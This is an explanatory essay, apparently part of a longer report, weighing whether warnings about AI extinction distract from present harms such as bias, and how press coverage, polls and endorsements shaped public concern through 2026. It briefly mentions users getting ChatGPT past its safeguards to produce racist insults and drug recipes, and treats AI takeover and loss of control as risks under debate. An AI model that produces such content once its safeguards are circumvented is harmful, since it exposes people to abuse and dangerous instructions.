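The experiments measured the effect of reading five headlines once, and months of coverage could work differently. They also measured concern, and participants could rate two dangers as very worrying without choosing between them. Newspapers have limited space, so a story about extinction may replace one about a biased algorithm. The control group read no headlines at all, so a comparison with it cannot show what readers miss when that happens.

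An earlier experiment had a similar result. According to Häggström, Friedrich found in 2023 that people who had first read about AI safety concerns were more willing to support work on the problems AI ethicists study. Both experiments count against the idea that warnings about extinction make people care less about present harms, but neither shows where newsroom space, money or political effort goes.

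### Laws, searches, followers and grants

In December 2023 Grunewald looked at these other resources by comparing the months before that spring's warnings with the months after. Grunewald works in AI governance and feels closer to the safety researchers than to their critics.

Politicians were still addressing present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had criticised the talk of extinction, called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights, though bills are easy to introduce and most never become law. The British summit at Bletchley Park is better evidence for the critics, because three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk and one dealt with democracy,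 rights and fairness. Grunewald accepted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harms, but argued that international meetings naturally concentrate on global dangers.

Google searches for well-known critics and their organisations mostly held steady or rose. Grunewald also used a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other subjects. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero, though interest in copyright seemed to fall and interest in the Algorithmic Justice League seemed to rise by about the same amount. On Twitter, critics such as Bender and Whittaker gained followers faster than before.

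Funders also kept supporting the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute. On 1 November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

All of this is weak evidence, as Grunewald admitted. ChatGPT had increased interest in almost everything to do with AI, so present harms could have gained attention and still have received less than they would have without the warnings. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, and the data cover barely half a year after the warnings. The number of people who follow a critic on Twitter is also a poor measure of whether anyone acts on what the critic writes. Still, any prediction that support for work on present harms would collapse immediately was wrong.

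Later events are harder to tally, but legislators have continued to address both kinds of risk. In May 2025 Congress made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. That autumn, Governor Newsom of California signed SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic had supported, and two weeks later he signed a law that protects children who use companion chatbots. The largest American setback, Donald Trump's revocation of Biden's executive order in January 2025, affected both causes.

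Talk about extinction has also faded. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) remarked that people had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. Three weeks later, Cory Doctorow's blog post *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (mostlysignssomeportents, 2026) still called worry about intelligent machines "at best a distraction". If warnings about extinction had been holding back action on present harms, that action should have sped up when the warnings faded. In Washington it mostly did not, because the new administration wanted fewer rules of any kind. The change of government makes this weak evidence, but it suggests that opponents of regulation hindered work on bias more than safety campaigners did.

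Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic who thinks estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think warnings distract from present harms. He thought the evidence did not support the charge, whether the effect was on individual opinions or on the coalitions that influence policy. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other since Biden's order, even though they were unwilling to work together. His change of mind carries some weight because he remains sceptical about the danger itself.

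### How the argument fails, according to philosophers

Swoboda and colleagues used articles and interviews to reconstruct a more elaborate version of the charge. In this version, talk of existential risk distracts from present harms through four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for future AI. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

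Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT is the simpler explanation, because it could have caused both the investment and the fear. AI executives have a great deal of influence, but so did tobacco and energy executives, who usually played down the dangers of their products.

People who reject this charge also doubt that companies talk about the future to avoid discussing present harms. When Google's image generator produced historically inaccurate pictures in February 2024, the company's chief executive called the results "unacceptable" and took the feature offline. In the same year, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills against deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill about catastrophic risk.

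The point about investment is convincing, but the one about Newsom is weaker, because the bill he vetoed had already taken up California legislators' time for most of the year. Swoboda and colleagues also rely on Grunewald's figures for their claim that attention to present harms has held up, so the two works don't independently confirm it.

Their most important objection is that even if all four effects were real, they would not necessarily cause distraction. Häggström explains why with two models of attention. In the first, safety and ethics share a fixed amount of attention, so one can gain only at the other's expense. In the second, a warning about safety makes people take the whole subject of AI more seriously, so total attention grows and some of the increase may go to ethics. Which model is right is an empirical question, and the answer may differ for a reader, a foundation and a parliament.

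Swoboda and colleagues concede that the warnings could distract somewhat from present harms. Someone worried about bias may want developers to remove prejudice from their training data, but someone worried about an AI takeover may think this does nothing to prevent one. A developer with only one team to spare would have to choose which of the two concerns to work on.

The argument also depends on its fourth premise, that the priority is wrong. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to Nature's editorial, challenges it with the risk-management rule that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about seals failing in the cold. Price accepts that money and time are limited. His rule supports giving some of both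 to a danger that leading scientists take seriously, but it does not determine how much or justify neglecting a harm that is certain and already happening.

### What remains of the charge

The charge is strongest where time or space is fixed. An editor who leads the front page with a warning about extinction cannot lead with another story that day. This is probably rare, since few articles about AI mention existential risk, but article counts do not show which stories the warnings displaced in the weeks when they were most prominent.

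*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports a warning from Britain's House of Lords that exaggerated fears of existential risk must not distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation. The article adds that a list of immediate harms drawn up in rich countries can itself overlook people elsewhere, and mentions the misinformation campaigns that Kenya experienced before language models arrived. Shifting attention from existential risk to immediate harms therefore does not guarantee that the people with the least power are heard.

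Safety campaigners have their own practical reason to talk about present harms. According to the Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete*, messages about extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and people become more concerned about AI when they hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs. This is consistent with the ratings in the Zurich experiments.

Independent testing, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents would help with both present harms and the dangers people warn about. When ChatGPT appeared, users quickly found ways round the safeguards meant to stop it from producing racist insults or drug recipes. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Häggström quotes, pointed out that people who want less racist AI and people who fear being killed by it face the same problem, which is that the leading companies do not know how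 to control their systems.

Some measures would address only present harms or only future risks. A law limited to the most powerful models would not cover a simple program that rejects women's job applications, and an audit of that program would not help contain a superintelligence. Legislators with time for only one of these measures have to decide which danger matters more.

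## How repeated coverage changes which questions count as serious

Editors decide how much space to give two dangers long before legislators choose between them. The classic test of whether this affects the public is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972), which compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important during the 1968 American presidential election with what their news sources emphasised.

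"The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media" (1972) compared the issues that voters in Chapel Hill considered most important with those in the campaign news. It drew on interviews with 100 registered voters who had not firmly chosen a candidate, each of whom was asked to name the main issues regardless of what the politicians were saying. The news came from five newspapers, two magazines and two television news programmes, which together supplied nearly all of the town's political information. The correlation between the voters' answers and the coverage was 0.967 for major stories and 0.979 for minor ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the answers of voters who leaned towards a candidate matched the news as a whole better than the news about their own party.

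These figures are less conclusive than they look. The paper's tables list only five main issues, so a change in the rank of one issue could have lowered the correlation a good deal. The study also compared voters as a group with the news as a whole, not each person's concerns with what that person had read. McCombs and Shaw wrote that their correlations did not prove the press had set the agenda. Voters and editors could both have been reacting to the same events, such as the Vietnam War. McCombs and Shaw thought this unlikely, because most people could follow national politics only through the news. That argument is weaker for chatbots, which people can try for themselves, but it still holds for human extinction, which nobody can observe.

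The paper quotes the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who wrote that the press often fails when it tells people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". If he was right, years of stories about AI risk could make it a respectable question without persuading many people of an answer.

### Three explanations for the rise of AI risk

Repeated press coverage is only one possible reason AI risk became a public question. Prominent people may have made the concern respectable by endorsing it, or the AI systems themselves may have given people cause to worry. Each explanation predicts a different order of events.

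| Explanation | Expected order | What fits | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Coverage grows first, and concern rises and falls with it | The warning of September 2026 spread as people repeated it | In 2023 a new product came before the surge in coverage |
| Endorsement | A famous person speaks, then coverage and concern grow | Politicians quoted the 2023 extinction statement within months | Musk and Hawking started no lasting debate in 2014, and Jacob Coxon was unknown in 2026 |
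| Events and advances | A system does something new, then experts, reporters and the public react | ChatGPT came first, and Geoffrey Hinton said that recent progress had changed his mind | AI kept improving through 2024 while governments lost interest, and the July 2026 attack drew less attention than a resignation eight weeks later |

No single explanation fits both alarms, but a combination of three fits better. An event makes the warning believable, a prominent person or an insider gives reporters a reason to cover it, and repeated coverage spreads it to everyone else. In 2014 there was an endorsement but no event that ordinary people could see. By September 2026 there had been a break-in, and an insider then gave reporters a reason to cover the warning. But a three-part theory can explain almost any sequence of events after it has happened, so this one needs a stricter test than two alarms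 can provide.

In 1973 the communication researcher Ray Funkhouser compared American news coverage in the 1960s with opinion polls and with statistics about the problems themselves. The public's ranking of problems followed the coverage fairly closely, but coverage of Vietnam, campus unrest and urban riots peaked a year or two before the events did. A similar study of AI would need monthly counts of stories about extinction, a consistent measure of what the systems can do, and repeated polls with the same question. The available polls are months or years apart, too far apart to separate the effects of GPT-4, the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google, which all came within seven weeks.

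### From Bletchley Park to the Security Council

Eminent people seem to have influenced governments more than the public. British Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in May 2023. On 7 June, eight days after all three signed the Center for AI Safety's statement, Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

At that summit, at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration did not mention extinction, so the governments accepted a milder claim than the one that had helped bring them together.

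Britain and the United States announced AI safety institutes at about the same time, and several other countries followed. The institutes have permanent staff who test models whether or not newspapers are covering the question. The summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in February 2026. The reports set out the evidence and record where experts disagree, including about loss of control, without concluding that a catastrophe is likely. A question can therefore be serious enough to need regular official review even though its answer is unknown.

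The UN Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023, and Jack Clark of Anthropic spoke at it. On 23 September 2026, two weeks after Coxon's resignation, Altman and Amodei briefed the Council themselves, as the Associated Press reported.

Other officials dismissed the question. The United States and Britain declined to sign the closing declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. That June the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the "doomer narratives" had been wrong, since the leading models performed about equally well and none had raced ahead by improving itself. A month later another White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI.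 In September 2026 President Trump rejected a ban on superintelligence, arguing that America should lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026).

Only Sacks disputed the danger of AI. Kratsios objected to who would govern it, and Trump wanted America to build it first, which someone who believes AI is extremely dangerous could also want. Still, all three treated the danger as a question that needed an answer.

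### What the news did to opinions of ChatGPT

McCombs and Shaw could not say whether the voters who read most about an issue were the ones who cared about it. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) looked for that link by questioning the same Dutch people repeatedly in 2023. They wanted to know whether newspapers were starting a moral panic about ChatGPT, meaning a burst of hostile public debate that exaggerates a threat.

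The analysis covers four rounds of questions between January and October, with 1,212 people in the first and 750 in the last. Participants had said how many days a week they read each of 11 news outlets. The researchers collected 2,056 articles from those outlets that mentioned ChatGPT, and software rated the sentences about it as negative, neutral or positive. The researchers then combined the articles with people's reading habits to estimate how much coverage each person had seen in the four weeks before each round, and its tone.

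News coverage helped people learn that ChatGPT existed. The share who had heard of it rose from 56 to 88 per cent. Among people who had not yet heard of it, the researchers' model predicted that 54 per cent of those with high exposure to the coverage would do so by the next round, compared with 45 per cent of those with low exposure.

Coverage had no detectable effect on what people thought of ChatGPT. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (it will make society better), the average was 3.58 in the first round and 3.59 in the last, though each round added people who had only just heard of ChatGPT. The average dipped to 3.32 in March and April, around the time of the pause letter, and then recovered. People who had probably seen more negative articles did not become more negative. The proportion of negative sentences in the articles fell slightly.

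This is close to what Cohen's remark suggests, but it does not fully test agenda-setting, because Dubèl and colleagues did not ask how important AI was compared with other problems. Their software also rated only sentences that named ChatGPT, so an article about Hinton's fears for humanity might hardly have counted. Since they found no panic, they could not show what newspapers do during one. Hoes and Gilardi did change people's ratings of AI with headlines, but the Dutch results give reason to doubt that such effects accumulate over months.

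### A worry that many share and few put first

Polls during the alarm of September 2026 found that fear of AI was very common. In Politico's poll of 2,064 American adults, run from 13 to 15 September, 17 per cent said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze. These add up to 63 per cent, so the Express Tribune's headline, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), was fair. But beneath it the newspaper wrote that about two thirds "warn of moderate risk", which merged three different answers into the mildest.

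The 17 per cent are more pessimistic than most safety researchers. It is hard to believe that one American adult in six lives as though humanity were almost certainly doomed, and people can give a pollster an answer without acting on it. Some respondents may have been expressing anger at the industry or general gloom.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival from AI. This is a weaker statement than seeing at least a moderate risk, so the ten-point difference from the result two weeks earlier does not show that fear had grown. The computer scientist Brian O'Neill, who commented on the results for the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others.

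YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is more useful for judging change because it tracks the same worry over three years. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of American liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Both groups lived through the same advances in AI, so those advances alone cannot explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have grown more suspicious of AI as the Trump administration embraced it, or the two groups may have read different news.

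The alarm did little to change Americans' overall view of AI. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September, 69 per cent said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Yet the share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society was 39 per cent, up from 36 per cent in August, a difference that chance alone could produce in a poll of 1,277 people. On policy, 55 per cent said slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

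People rank AI much lower when they have to compare it with other problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. The Centre for Future Generations reported that respondents considered AI less important than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. The survey predates the alarm of 2026, and the September figures on concern cannot show whether AI has since moved up the list.

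Many people can worry about AI even when few rank it as their top concern, because a poll respondent can say yes to every danger mentioned but can put only one first. If 73 people in a hundred worry about AI but all of them worry more about the rent, nobody ranks AI first. A politician who ignores AI then loses few votes, even though most voters would like something done.

This may also explain why official policy changed direction so easily. The Centre for Future Generations paper points out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide what happens. Sunak called a summit with little public demand for one, and Washington faced little public protest when it dropped the word "safety" two years later.

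### Why extinction messages have not mobilised people

The same paper tries to explain why frightening statements by famous scientists have not produced a mass movement. Its four authors come from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the centre itself, and they want the public to demand regulation. They name three psychological barriers.

1. People avoid reminders of death. When a message forces the subject on them, they tend to dismiss it and hold more firmly to what they already believe.
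2. People underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity keeps doubling. A forecast in which AI improves itself faster and faster therefore feels unrealistic to them.
3. People engage more easily with what they can relate to their own lives, and nobody has experienced an AI takeover.

To find out what might work better, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for instance by signing a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Existential risk did worst overall, coming last or second to last in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of six.

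This method compares messages with one another, so it shows that people preferred the other themes, but it does not show that the extinction messages had no effect. Three messages is also a very small sample, and one odd sentence about an AI therapist was enough to lower the result for the whole mental health theme. The test did not examine the three barriers, which come from earlier research on other subjects.

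One of the paper's own examples conflicts with the first barrier. The paper praises *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, for mobilising the public, although few films remind people of death more forcefully. According to a footnote, viewers knew about Hiroshima and many remembered the Second World War, which explains how the film got past the third barrier. But if reminders of death make people turn away, the film should still have failed at the first.

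Online search data support the paper's broader complaint. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low through the open letters of 2023 and the Bletchley summit, and searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. The alarm of 2026 has since shown that a warning of extinction can reach an enormous audience, but it is less clear whether such a warning can get people to act.

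The forum post *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* compares a protest with a petition. In February 2026 the campaign group PauseAI held its largest protest yet, in London, and about 300 people came. In the same period a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures and stopped the project. Signing a petition takes less effort than going to a protest, so the real difference is smaller than the numbers suggest. But the people in Pennsylvania also had a nearby building to oppose and a local decision they could change, while people who fear superintelligence have neither.

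### Who counts as an expert

Coverage also affects whose opinions people hear. Prospect reported that Emily Bender complained in September 2026 about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". She argued that countering the power of technology companies takes many kinds of expertise. Gary Marcus's complaint that engineers predict disasters outside their own field supports her argument.

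Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge (2023) summarised their Canadian project in *News coverage of artificial intelligence reflects business and government hype*. They had counted who appeared in newspapers from 2012 to 2021, before the recent alarms, and interviewed journalists. Yoshua Bengio's name appeared nearly 500 times in 344 articles. The most-cited critic of AI was Stephen Hawking, with 71 mentions, and social scientists were almost absent. One journalist asked who could be better placed to talk about AI than the people who make it.

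Bengio appeared in those years mostly as a champion of Canadian AI. When he began to warn about AI in 2023, reporters already had his contact details and readers knew his name. Reporters' habit of asking the people who built AI had made the coverage favourable, and it also helped the warnings spread. It may have shaped the criticism too, since the best-known objection to AI in those newspapers came from a physicist who feared for the human race rather than from anyone who studied AI's effects on workers or welfare claimants.

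In a second paper, *Freezing out* (Dandurand, McKelvey and Roberge, 2023), the same researchers describe how coverage can close a debate. They used software to find the main topics in five major Canadian newspapers and interviewed English- and French-language journalists. Researchers and policymakers were arguing about AI, but little of the argument reached readers. The paper calls this a "cold controversy" and attributes it more to routine than to censorship. The government had committed more than a billion dollars to AI, scientists sat on the bodies that promoted it, and reporters turned to those scientists for comment. Through their normal work, the government, scientists and reporters together presented AI as an economic opportunity that hardly anyone disputed.

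Canada is an unusual case, because AI was a national project there and a few scientists were famous. The three American newspapers that Vicsek and colleagues studied took a more cautious tone.

Repeated coverage can make a question about danger seem settled in the same way, before anyone has answered it. If every interviewer asks how soon a superintelligence might kill people, viewers hear nothing about whether anyone can build one, and the doubters in the "sceptics box" seem to be disputing an established fact. Similarly, if every columnist dismisses the warnings as marketing, readers never learn which step of the argument is weak.

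### Whether repeated alarms wear people out

People who hear repeated warnings may stop listening. There is good evidence of this for dangers that come and go. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes in the United States killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false alarms.

The evidence on AI is contradictory. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the Seismic Foundation for a fall in concern about loss of control, from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while campaigners were talking more about extinction. But the Centre for Future Generations paper, two of whose authors work for the foundation, says that such concern has held steady at around 60 per cent across polls. Differences in how the polls worded their questions could explain the conflict. Without the exact questions, the drop is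 not good evidence of fatigue.

General fatigue with AI warnings seems unlikely, since the September 2026 warning drew a larger reaction than Jan Leike's similar one in 2024, and liberals have become more worried. Conservatives' worry stayed level. Reporters may tire sooner than readers. The AI employees' open letter of July 2026 attracted little attention, perhaps because such letters were no longer new.

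A weakening response to repeated warnings can look like fatigue even when nobody is tired of them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey of 89 people at Harvard who heard a talk and a debate about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median estimate of the risk, if nobody restrained AI development, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered one. Of the self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20 per cent lowered it. The audience had chosen to come, and the survey did not measure whether the change lasted. But if newcomers respond most, each alarm will move fewer people than the one before because fewer people will be new to the argument.

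To tell these apart, researchers would have to question the same people through several alarms, and the Dutch panel ended in October 2023, after only one. They would also have to decide what counts as a false alarm. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, but most warnings about AI have no date. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within a decade does have one, but it leaves almost a 90 per cent chance that nothing of the kind happens. If nothing does, many people will remember a failed prophecy, even though his estimate made that the more likely outcome.
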